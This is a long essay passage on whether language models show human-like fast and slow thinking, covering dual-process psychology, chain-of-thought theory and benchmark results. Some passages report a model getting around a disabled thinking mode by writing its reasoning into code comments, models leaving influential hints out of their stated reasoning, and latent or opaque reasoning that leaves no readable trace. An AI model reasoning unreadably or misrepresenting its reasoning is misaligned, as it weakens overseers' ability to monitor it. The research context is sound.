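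De Neys says the formula is probably too simple. For instance, it assigns the same uncertainty to two faint intuitions as to two strong ones. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths, but then U would be zero when a person has no intuitions, so someone facing a completely new problem would never start to think.

There is some evidence that conflicting intuitions trigger deliberation. People who give the tempting answer usually take longer and feel less confident than they do on a control problem, such as one where the large tray has 11 red marbles. Some studies have not found this difference, but it suggests that people also sense the other answer. *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* reports an experiment with 263 people that varied whether a description evoked one stereotype or two competing ones, and its results support the idea. But Beucler and De Neys found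 that people who were less sure of a wrong first answer were no more likely to correct it, though these people may have thought harder and still failed.

Even if De Neys's mechanism is right, slow thinking could still reach answers that fast thinking cannot. In his formula, a single intuition of strength 0.3 gives an uncertainty of 0.7, which is enough to start deliberation. A person could therefore notice that a hunch was weak and then work out an answer that fast thinking had never produced. When commentators proposed a similar trigger, De Neys replied that they still had to explain why the hunch would feel weak. That is a good reply for the marble problem, where the wrong hunch is often strong, but on an unfamiliar problem, lack of practice is enough to explain the weakness. It is also possible that both answers come to mind quickly, but only slow thinking can reliably choose between them.

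### Long multiplication

The main objection to De Neys is that these experiments use short puzzles, most of which require only rules or words that adults already know. Nobody multiplies 4,739 by 8,126 by intuition. De Neys himself illustrates deliberation with a smaller problem, 220 × 30. One multiplies 22 by 3 to get 66, then counts the two zeros and appends them to get 6,600, keeping each result in mind for the next step. He accepted in his reply to commentators that exclusivity holds in unfamiliar domains, where people have not had a chance to make the answer automatic.

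Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, agrees that exclusivity is wrong but doubts that experiments of this kind can show what each type of thinking can do. These experiments measure whether one process interferes with another, which reveals little about how the second would work by itself. A person who chooses the large tray may still be able to compare proportions quickly when no tempting answer interferes.

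Intelligence tests are a harder case for fast thinking. In one common type, people choose the shape that completes a grid of abstract shapes. Charbit, Boissin and De Neys (2024), in *Sound Intuiting in Intelligence Tests*, gave such puzzles to 100 people, with ten seconds for the first answer. They classed 12 percent as intuitors, whose first answers were consistently right, and 38 percent as deliberators, who needed more time. The other half were inaccurate. *Intuition and Deliberation in Fluid Intelligence Tests* reports two studies with a similar result. People reached most of their correct answers by correcting a first response, and just over 20 percent of the good reasoners were consistently right from the start. In these studies, most people who did well relied on slow thinking, but some did not need it.

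The claim that fast thinking "can't" reach an answer could mean three things. The weakest is that fast thinking reaches the answer less often than slow thinking does. This is true of most of the puzzles in these experiments, but the size of the gain varied: deliberation raised accuracy by 2 percentage points on the logical arguments and by 17 on the word puzzles. Both results fit the weakest meaning, so a forecaster can't infer a capability jump from it.

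A stronger meaning is that fast thinking can't reach the answer without practice. This fits what De Neys concedes about unfamiliar domains, and it probably describes the shape puzzles for many people. Under this meaning, exclusivity depends on who is thinking and when. For example, an adult can multiply 3 by 10 intuitively, but a child can't yet.

In the strongest sense, "cannot" means that no amount of practice would let fast thinking reach the answer. Long multiplication is a plausible example. A child learning the times tables up to 10 needs to remember only 55 products, since 3 × 7 and 7 × 3 are the same. But there are more than 40 million pairs of four-digit numbers, too many to memorize, so people have to use a procedure whose later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

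Two-response experiments can't settle whether any answer is out of reach of fast thinking in this strongest sense. De Neys points out that when people answer correctly under a deadline, a defender of exclusivity can always say they had time for a little deliberation. A critic can likewise attribute failures to a lack of practice. The case for strict exclusivity therefore has to rest on how many steps the task requires, how far each step depends on the last, and whether a shortcut exists.

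### How practice makes slow skills fast

De Neys proposes that most good intuitions began as deliberate answers. An eight-year-old who is learning to multiply works out 3 × 10 by adding 10 + 10 + 10. With repetition, the child increasingly recalls "30" automatically instead of calculating it. Years of schoolwork on fractions could likewise make it intuitive, in the marble problem, that one in ten is better than nine in a hundred.

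Practice can also shorten a procedure without replacing it with a memorized answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, the ball's price is half of what remains after subtracting the price difference from the total: (1.10 − 1.00) / 2 = 0.05. Someone who knows this rule can solve any puzzle of the same form without setting up an equation, and changing the numbers barely changes the amount of thinking required.

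Fast thinking sometimes reaches an answer by a different process from slow thinking. An adult who immediately answers "30" may have to go back to adding tens to justify it. De Neys reports that people who immediately gave the right answer to reasoning problems often struggled to explain it, but usually could after deliberating. Some researchers suspect that quick judgments of validity depend on surface features that valid arguments tend to share. If so, these judgments should match slow thinking on ordinary arguments but fail on arguments where those features are misleading.

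De Neys acknowledges little direct evidence for this account of where good intuitions come from, and studies of practice have had mixed results. In *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem*, Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys (2019) found that most people kept making the same mistake. In *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) used 100 versions of the puzzle and found that the people who learned were as likely to improve through immediate insight as through careful deliberation.

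Explaining the logic of a problem seems to improve people's intuitive answers more than repetition does. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, used training to improve people's intuitive answers to bat-and-ball problems. *Debiasing System 1* (2022), by the same group, tested short explanations on other classic puzzles, such as the engineers and boxers problem, and found that they shifted people's intuitions towards the logical answer. People may therefore need to understand an answer before practice can make it automatic. Slow thinking would then be important even where fast thinking can reach the same answers, because it would supply the answers that people later learn to give intuitively.

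For premise 2, this means a list of tasks that need slow thinking can go out of date as the thinker learns. This may also apply to machines, because developers can train a neural network to imitate the results of search. The premise is most likely to hold for long problems with new content, where each step depends on the one before and no shortcut is available. A forecaster who expects slow thinking to produce abilities that fast thinking could never acquire should look for tasks of that kind. On other tasks, slow thinking's advantage may last only until fast thinking has had enough training.

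## Whether language models have fast and slow thinking

In premise 3, a model that answers immediately is like a person who has only fast thinking, and in premise 4, a chain of thought is like slow thinking. If these similarities are close, forecasters can use findings about people to predict how a chain of thought will affect a model. If they are limited to one or two features, forecasters can use only the findings that depend on those features.

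### The features one by one

| Feature | Single pass | Chain of thought | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | One pass per token | Yes, on the same question |
| Effort | Roughly fixed | Grows with length | Partly |
| Autonomy | Runs when called | Made of the same passes | No |
| Working memory | Only inside the network | Results stay in the text | Yes, the closest match |
| Awareness | No accepted test | No accepted test | Unknown |
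| Susceptibility to bias | Varies by bias | Varies by bias | No |

Speed distinguishes direct answers from chain-of-thought answers only when the question is the same. A model that writes a long essay directly runs hundreds of forward passes, more than it needs for a short chain of thought about the bat-and-ball problem. Roitman, who classes all language models as slow thinking, estimates that they typically take half a second to five seconds to make decisions that specialized single-pass programs can make in 10 to 70 milliseconds.

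Language models match slow thinking less closely on effort. Slow thinking draws on a person's limited attention, which is why memorizing a pattern of dots at the same time can disrupt it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains this interference by supposing that the second task repeatedly takes over a "global workspace", which holds whatever the mind is working on. Language models have no such bottleneck between tasks, since an operator can run two copies side by side. A longer chain of thought also adds more passes through the model without making each one harder.

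Autonomy, one of Evans and Stanovich's two defining features, doesn't separate a single pass from a chain of thought. A single pass runs whenever the program calls it, just as fast thinking runs whenever its trigger appears. But a chain of thought is made of the same passes, and no second mechanism controls them. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* describes deliberation as a learned habit of producing long chains of thought rather than the work of a separate system.

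People also move between fast and slow thinking as the situation demands, whereas training and settings largely determine how much a model reasons, according to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. But the contrast isn't absolute. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when one of the options it was choosing from was already selected. The model may have used the extra reasoning to evaluate the preselection, much as people take longer when two answers conflict.

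Working memory, the other defining feature, gives the analogy its best support. A model that writes out steps can build on them, while one that answers immediately has to hold any intermediate result inside the network. The match is imperfect because human working memory is small and fades, whereas the text in front of a model doesn't fade, so it is more like a sheet of paper. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* tested people and models on short puzzles designed to be confusing. People did reasonably well when they could look back and forth between the statements and the question, but when rereading was harder, their accuracy fell below that of a range of models.

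There is no accepted test for awareness in a language model, and a written chain of thought is poor evidence of it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers added a hint to a question. The hint changed the models' answers, but the models usually didn't mention it in their reasoning. People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning, so this doesn't clearly distinguish models from people.

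### Puzzles and biases

If a chain of thought works like slow thinking in the traditional theory, it should protect models from the errors that fast thinking causes. Early tests seemed to support this, since writing out steps helped GPT-3 on Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles. But ChatGPT-4 solved most of them without writing out steps, so the puzzles soon stopped being useful for comparing answers with and without steps.

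More recent models do far better than people on some classic puzzles. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* used a modified version of the Wason card task. In English, Gemini got it right every time, Claude 98.3 percent of the time and ChatGPT 84.9 percent, against 19 percent for people. In Russian, ChatGPT's score fell to 45.3 percent, slightly below the Russian-speaking participants' 49.1 percent. Someone who has worked out the logic of the task should be able to apply it in any language they know well, so the drop suggests that ChatGPT's success depended partly on wording. The high scores in English may partly reflect how often the puzzle appears in English text.

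Kraishan ran a more direct test with 30 management decisions, each in a neutral version and a version with an added feature that should make no difference, such as an irrelevant number or a description in terms of losses instead of gains. The test covered six biases and seven models from four families, and compared each reasoning model with a counterpart that answered without long reasoning. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible effect), the added feature moved the reasoning models' answers by 0.03 more than their counterparts', a difference that chance could explain. The effect also did not reliably shrink as a model wrote more.

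The models showed only one of the six biases, anchoring, in the same direction as people. Anchoring is when a number someone has just seen, even an irrelevant one, pulls their next estimate toward it. On four of the other five biases, the models leaned the opposite way from people, but with five decisions per bias, this was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five of its items, which more thinking had not done. That reduction just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

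Kraishan treats these findings as evidence against the analogy with slow thinking. They are evidence against the popular version, in which deliberation removes bias, but weaker evidence that models differ from actual people, because extra time corrected few of people's wrong answers in the two-response experiments. A chain of thought that leaves most biases in place may be closer to human deliberation than the process the traditional theory describes.

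More reasoning can make language models less susceptible to one influence and more susceptible to another. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, 3,600 simulated shoppers run by six recent models chose one product from each of six categories in an online grocery store. Some saw a preselected product, which the study classed as an influence on fast thinking. Others saw a social cue, which it classed as an influence on slow thinking. High reasoning effort weakened the effect of the preselected product, mainly in each company's flagship model, and strengthened the effect of the social cue, mainly in the smaller models.

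This fits a dual-process account in which deliberation has weaknesses of its own. A forecaster who expected slow thinking to make models more robust in general would have been wrong. When more reasoning improves robustness, it can be expensive. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that more reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to nudges. But it estimated that in one condition GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium.

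Other evidence fits the stereotype that slow thinking is more logical. In conversation, "some of the guests left" usually implies that others stayed, although in strict logic it is also true if they all left. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" in the strict sense. That reading suits logic problems, but it may miss what a user means in ordinary conversation.

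In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) looked for the two kinds of thinking in what models know rather than in how they answer. They suggest that language models can be considered System 1 machines by design, because the models learn statistical associations from text. They built word networks from free associations to represent System 1, and from definitions and categories to represent System 2. In the human networks, gender stereotypes were weaker in the System 2 versions, but the pattern was inconsistent in networks from two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

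But the comparison is uneven, because the human associations came from thousands of volunteers, while the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference work that specialists compiled. The weaker stereotypes may reflect careful editing as much as slow thinking.

### Response times and the length of reasoning

The most striking evidence for the likeness comes from comparing how long people and models take to solve problems. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave both the same problems. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought, since a model's speed in seconds depends mostly on its hardware. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the published study covered seven types of problem. Arithmetic took both people and models the least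 work, and ARC puzzles took the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) compare human response times with the number of tokens used by their main model, DeepSeek-R1. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and reached 0.97 across types, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Within a type, human times therefore accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the length of the model's reasoning. This is still notable because nobody had trained the model to match human timing. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven data points.

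Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues objected in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026) that the match might be superficial. If the tokens represent work that a problem requires, removing them should lower accuracy. They varied the amount of reasoning by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from none to high, and accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model's reasoning was also about as long for adding one-digit numbers as for adding two-digit numbers, although people took longer to add two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learned to write more about harder problems because those problems had longer solutions in the training examples.

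Two points weaken this objection. First, accuracy can't change much on a task that is already easy for a model. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) left arithmetic out of a similar analysis because every reasoning model had scored close to the maximum. Second, if models had only copied longer solutions to harder problems, those trained purely by imitation should match human times at least as well as those trained by reinforcement learning. But Hu and Wang cite a study in which training smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's chains of thought preserved their form, while the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

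Hu and Wang also compared easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as sums with and without carrying, in two gpt-oss models at three effort settings. The harder problems took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, though some of the differences were too small to be reliable. Token counts therefore seem to track difficulty, at least roughly.

Models may not need special training in long reasoning to use more tokens on problems that take people longer. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked 120 people to choose the likelier of two explanations for what happened between the beginning and end of a short story. These problems have no formal features that indicate how hard they are. After controlling for text length, the time people took correlated with the number of tokens used by each of the seven reasoning models, with coefficients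 from 0.23 to 0.55. The correlation was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in long reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Arthur had told V3 to think step by step, so this comparison was between trained and untrained chains of thought and did not test models that answer in a single pass.

People and models also tended to fail on the same items. When R1 chose the right explanation, 82.5 percent of people did too, compared with 47.8 percent when R1 was wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing.

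The similarity between people and models disappears when one compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Wang reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues and found that on the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed ones. People often gave up after only a few changes to the grid. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Failed chains of thought also contained more expressions such as "wait" and "actually", even after adjusting for length.

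A test of intuitive reasoning showed a similar contrast, but the results of a relational reasoning test were less clear because each model made only five to eight mistakes on it. Each model had also tried each problem only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same problem instead of repeated attempts by a single model.

People and reasoning models appear to find similar problems hard but respond to difficulty differently. A person who keeps working on a problem probably sees some prospect of success, while a model that keeps going is more likely to be stuck. Forecasters should therefore not assume that more thinking time means more success for a model, as it might for a diligent student.

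### Settings that don't do what their names suggest

Many experiments use a model's effort setting as a switch between fast and slow thinking. Kraishan checked how many tokens the models actually used at limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens:

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
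| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude's token use rose steadily with the limit, and it stayed far below the higher limits. GPT-5.1 used almost the same number of tokens at every limit above zero, because the service converted the limits into a coarser effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 went on reasoning when the limit was zero. R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79 percent of calls, and Qwen3 did so in 52 percent.

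Hu and Wang found that raising the gpt-oss models' effort setting from low to high hardly changed how much they wrote when doing arithmetic. They concluded that the setting limits how much a model can write, while training determines how much it writes within that limit. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that raising effort made no significant difference on two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Such a result could mean that longer reasoning doesn't help with the task or that the setting barely lengthened the reasoning, and only counting the tokens can distinguish the two.

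A model can still reason step by step when its thinking mode is switched off. When testers disabled thinking in Claude Opus 4.5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, its score barely fell. The model could still run Python programs, so it wrote its reasoning as long comments in the code, had the program print something trivial, and repeated this until it had an answer. Models without a thinking mode can also write out steps in their ordinary replies. A comparison between "thinking" and "no thinking" may therefore involve a chain of thought in both cases.

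Even a thinking switch that works can change more than the amount of reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* points out that thinking switches and effort levels also alter the hidden instructions or formatting a model receives. It therefore bases its conclusions about the amount of thinking on experiments that kept the model and its instructions the same and varied only the number of thinking tokens.

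### Reasoning without writing

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, avoided these problems in late 2025 by requiring models to answer mathematics problems immediately, without writing out any steps. He estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every nine months across successive models.

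Instead of timing people, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 itself estimate how long each problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. If the estimates are all off by the same factor, the figure of three and a half minutes is wrong too, but the doubling time is not. The doubling time would be wrong if the estimates were off by a larger factor on longer problems.

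Three and a half minutes of mathematics is slow thinking for a person, so Premise 3 is false if it means that a model answering immediately can do only what people do quickly. Models can also solve a growing range of problems with an immediate answer, which supports the suspicion that lists of tasks needing slow thinking go out of date. If growth continued at the same rate, the horizon would be about nine minutes by the end of 2026. That is still far less than the hours of work that Brown reported for OpenAI's Olympiad model. A model's fixed number of layers also limits how many dependent steps it can carry out in one pass.

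Greenblatt also found that recent models did somewhat better when meaningless numbers, counting up from 1, followed the problem. The network processes these numbers along with the question, which may have let it do more computation. Arthur cites earlier work in which meaningless filler could replace a chain of thought on some tasks. But Greenblatt's prompt described the numbers as space to work on the problem, and that description may have caused the improvement instead. One way to test this would be to describe the same numbers as a distraction.

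Some researchers build models that reason in several steps without writing any of them down. Normally, a model turns its last hidden state, a long list of numbers produced inside the network, into a token before the next pass. In a design called Coconut, that hidden state goes straight back in as input, so the network can run several passes in a row before it produces a word. These passes are slow and sequential, like a chain of thought, but they leave no text to read. Written steps are therefore a poor test for slow thinking in machines.

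A better measure would count the steps of calculation. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a version of a measure that Google DeepMind researchers had defined. It is the length of the longest sequence of dependent calculations that a model can perform without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. The network's layers limit this depth in an ordinary language model, while in a model like Coconut it grows with every hidden pass. Unlike the labels "fast" and "slow", this measure would let a forecaster compare two designs without deciding which is more like a person.

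### One network or two

If slow thinking were a separate system, we might expect a model built from two networks to reason better than a single network. Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*. A base network, acting as System 1, passed its internal record of the text to a second network, the coprocessor. The coprocessor returned a short series of hidden messages, which the base network used to predict what came next. In the best version, the researchers trained the two networks together so that the base could learn to use the messages.

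On five standard tests, the pair built from GPT-2 averaged 48.5 percent, while a single network with the same number of extra hidden slots averaged 48.1 percent. With a small Qwen-3 model, the pair averaged 49.4 percent and the single network 40.7 percent, but these figures are harder to interpret because further training had by itself lowered that model's scores. The pair also had about twice as many parameters, and a single network of the same total size did better than the pair.

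On school mathematics problems, the jointly trained pair did about as well as the single network or slightly better, and giving either system more hidden messages helped little. The messages also showed little sign of specializing in different parts of a problem. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that current paired designs mostly add computation. They thought such designs might still work if training forced the messages to specialize. In their experiments, this kind of training restored some signs of structured reasoning but made the system worse at general language. Both base models were tiny by current standards, so the study can't rule out a benefit at larger scale, but it gives no reason to expect one simply because the brain may have two systems.

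### Deliberation depends on intuition

In answer to a question from Latent Space about where the analogy fails, Brown said that extra thinking helps only a capable model. Brown said fast and slow thinking are not "two independent paradigms". When researchers tried chain of thought on very small models, it did almost nothing, but it began to help as the models grew.

Brown conceded that this might be true of animals and people too. A pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. A very clever person with three weeks to study an unfamiliar game could probably play it well, but would be much faster after building some intuition for it. So Brown's objection applies to the idea that slow thinking is a component one can add to any system, but not to theories like Evans and Stanovich's, in which slow thinking works on what fast thinking supplies.

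A language model's slow reasoning depends on its fast responses because it produces each token in a chain of reasoning in a single pass. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, an error at any step ruins the answer, and the model never corrects itself. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it will solve the problem 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step it will succeed 82 percent of the time. Real models do correct some of their errors, so these figures are only illustrative, but a modest improvement in fast responses could make long reasoning suddenly worthwhile in the same way.

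*Putting reasons back into reasoning* draws a harsher conclusion from the same dependence, describing the models' step-by-step reasoning as System 1 "masquerading" as System 2. It gives the example of GPT-4, which could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not answer when asked who her son was. That is a failure of recall, though, and Brown's example of the unknown date of birth suggests that a person could not fix it by deliberating either. Whether a chain of thought is genuine slow thinking also matters less to a forecaster than whether it solves problems that the model cannot solve by answering immediately.

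Premises 3 and 4 are right only about working memory and the number of steps: a language model can do limited sequential work when it answers immediately, and more when it writes out intermediate steps. This would be true even if the rest of the comparison with people were wrong. It doesn't support forecasts that treat the two kinds of thinking as separate sources of progress, because a better base model improves both the immediate answer and every step of a longer one.

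## Why written reasoning steps help, and on which tasks

Chain of thought became a standard technique after *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Eight worked examples were enough for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to get the best score at the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Wei, Wang and colleagues also had a model write a row of dots in place of the steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dots did no better than an immediate answer, so extra length alone did not produce the gain. The design of the network explains why the steps help, without any appeal to psychology.

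### Rounds of calculation

Almost all language models are transformers, a type of network that processes all the tokens of a question in parallel. Each layer updates the network's record of every token, using what the layer below recorded about that token and the ones before it. Only the layers above can use the result, so in a network with 50 layers, a chain of calculations in which each depends on the last can be only about 50 rounds long. A longer question adds parallel work but doesn't raise this limit.

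A model can get around this limit by writing a token. The token joins the text that enters the bottom layer on the next pass, which can put it through another 50 rounds. A model that writes 1,000 tokens could carry out up to 50,000 rounds in sequence.

This only works if the token carries a result. A row of dots is the same whatever the network has calculated, so it can't pass a result on. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such filler still lets the network do more computation in parallel, which can help on tasks that parallel computation can solve. That may be why Greenblatt's models did somewhat better with meaningless numbers after the question.

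### What the theorems prove

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a transformer can solve when the number of steps it may write is a given function of n, the length of the question in tokens.

| Steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve |
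| About log n (10 for 1,000 tokens) | Slightly more at most |
| About n | Also anything a finite-state machine can solve |
| Any power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a time that is a power of n |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The transformer simulates the machine by writing down its state after each symbol, then looking up that state and the next symbol to compute the new state.

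Merrill and Sabharwal found no reasoning problem for which log n steps would help, where n is the length of the input. Li and colleagues give a reason so few steps add little. Ten yes-or-no tokens have only 1,024 possible combinations, and a wide enough network can try them all in parallel.

The limits on transformers that write no steps assume that the network calculates with limited precision. They also assume that a fixed number of parallel rounds is not enough to imitate every finite-state machine, which is a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The positive results need an idealised transformer, in which attention (the mechanism for looking up earlier tokens) gives equal weight to every token it selects and ignores the rest. They also need a small change to how each layer prepares its input.

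Li and colleagues modeled real hardware more closely by assuming that a transformer uses numbers with a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. Without written steps, such a transformer can't tell whether a long enough list of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s, and this result doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. With T written steps, it can compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can, because it can write one gate's output per token. This second result allows a different network for each input length.

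### Five cups and a ball

Suppose a ball is under cup 2 in a row of five, and someone makes six swaps:

| Swap | Position of the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 |
| 5 and 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | 5 |

A model that writes down the right-hand column needs only the previous position and the next swap to work out each entry. A game of 600 swaps takes 600 entries, each about as easy as the first.

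A model that writes no steps needs a shortcut. With two cups, it can count the swaps, because the ball is back where it started if the number is even. Transformers with enough precision can do this counting in parallel. More complicated shortcuts exist for three and four cups, but if the conjecture is true, there is none for five. Counting swaps still rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements of five cups, but the ball could be under any of the five.

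Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a similar game that used arbitrary rearrangements of five items instead of swaps. Some networks learned to write the intermediate results. Others received the same results during training but could not feed them back in as input, so any advantage for the first group could not come from extra training information. Only the networks that wrote the steps did well. The others mostly scored about 20 percent, no better than guessing one of five positions.

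However, the number of rounds needed grows slowly with the length of the game. A network can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement remains. That takes 10 rounds for about 1,000 swaps and 20 for about a million. A deep network could therefore, in principle, follow a very long game without writing anything, and the theorems don't give a length at which any particular model must fail.

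Other problems seem to allow no such merging. One example is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeat with that remainder. Starting from 3 and dividing by 11 gives 9, 4, 5 and 3. Cryptographers commonly assume that, for suitably chosen large numbers, nobody can skip ahead to a later result. On problems like this, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the length of the task.

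### What a network can compute and what it learns

He and colleagues measured how many rearrangements a small transformer can follow in one pass. They used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and gave the networks the correct running result at every position during training. A network with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. The longest test had 128, so the eight-layer figure may be an underestimate.

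Networks that wrote the result after every rearrangement got all 128 right. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, roughly chance. Accuracy fell similarly in networks trained with reinforcement learning.

Other results in the same study show that trained networks can fall far short of what their depth allows. The researchers tested a second puzzle that also has 60 possible states but, unlike the first, has a shortcut. Without a chain, the networks reached only 25 percent on the longest inputs, because training had not found the whole shortcut. Networks trained to write only some of the running results, such as every second one, scored no better than chance. Depth can't be the reason, since a four-layer network can follow about 30 rearrangements in a single pass.

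Large models had the same trouble. He and colleagues described an object with 60 possible orientations to several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, listed some turns, and asked for the final orientation. The largest model, using its full chain of thought, was right 62 percent of the time after four turns and 29 percent after eight. Without the chain, no model scored above 3 percent, even on versions of the puzzle that have a shortcut. A small network with the right training can handle four turns, so these models had enough layers but hadn't learned the skill.

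Merrill and Sabharwal had warned that a theorem showing some transformer can solve a problem by writing steps does not imply that training will produce that transformer. The theorem also doesn't explain why Wei and colleagues saw the gains emerge only in large models. Small models have fewer layers, so extra rounds should, if anything, help them more. The most likely explanation, from Brown's account of small models, is that a chain of steps is useful only if the model gets most of them right.

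A forecaster can know the depth of a single pass in advance. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) provides an algorithm that calculates an upper limit on this depth from a network's design. Redwood Research found that its own version of the measure mostly follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. Prompting and reinforcement learning do not change it. If closed models are similar, the faster growth in what models can answer immediately comes mainly from better use of their layers, including learned shortcuts.

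### Where steps raise scores

The theorems suggest that written steps should help most on tasks made of many dependent calculations. For *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step answers with direct ones, in 1,218 experiments. Steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network. The gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In the other categories, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

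Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. The largest gain was 66.9 points on GSM8K. On 13 datasets of knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, they found a statistically significant gain in 59 of 182 comparisons. Twenty-six of those 59 were on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and its harder successor. As much as 95 percent of the gain on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's output.

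The equals sign is a rough marker, because it also picks out any question where the model used a calculation. Still, the result links the gain to calculation rather than to reflection in general.

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out what the steps contributed. A model first turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. Then either the model answered directly from the plan, the model worked through the plan step by step, or an ordinary program executed it. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the improvement and working through it for much more. The ordinary program usually did best. If the benefit came from thinking harder about what the question meant, having the plan should have accounted for more of the improvement.

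These models had no special training in long reasoning, so the study could not show whether such training would spread the gains to other tasks. More recent evidence suggests that reasoning still helps on some tasks and not others. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises OptimalThinkingBench, a test of when reasoning is worthwhile. Extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategy games, but does little or nothing in 72 domains. That number depends on how the designers divided up their test, so it doesn't measure how much useful work would benefit from extra reasoning.

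Models can also do well on many exam questions when their answers must be short. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), models without built-in reasoning were limited to 32 tokens per answer and scored 68 to 95 percent on MMLU and on ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI.

He and colleagues found a different result in mathematics. They let four open reasoning models finish their chains of thought on competition problems, then replaced the chains with filler and made the models answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, since the model could still find the sentence that gave the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain.

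On one set of problems, the models solved between 13 and 33 percent without their chains of thought, and the largest model solved the most. But the share of problems that depended on the chain stayed between 52 and 60 percent at every model size. That share measures how heavily the models relied on their chains, which may differ from how much the problems required them, since a model trained to answer immediately might have solved more problems without a chain.

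### Where steps do little or do harm

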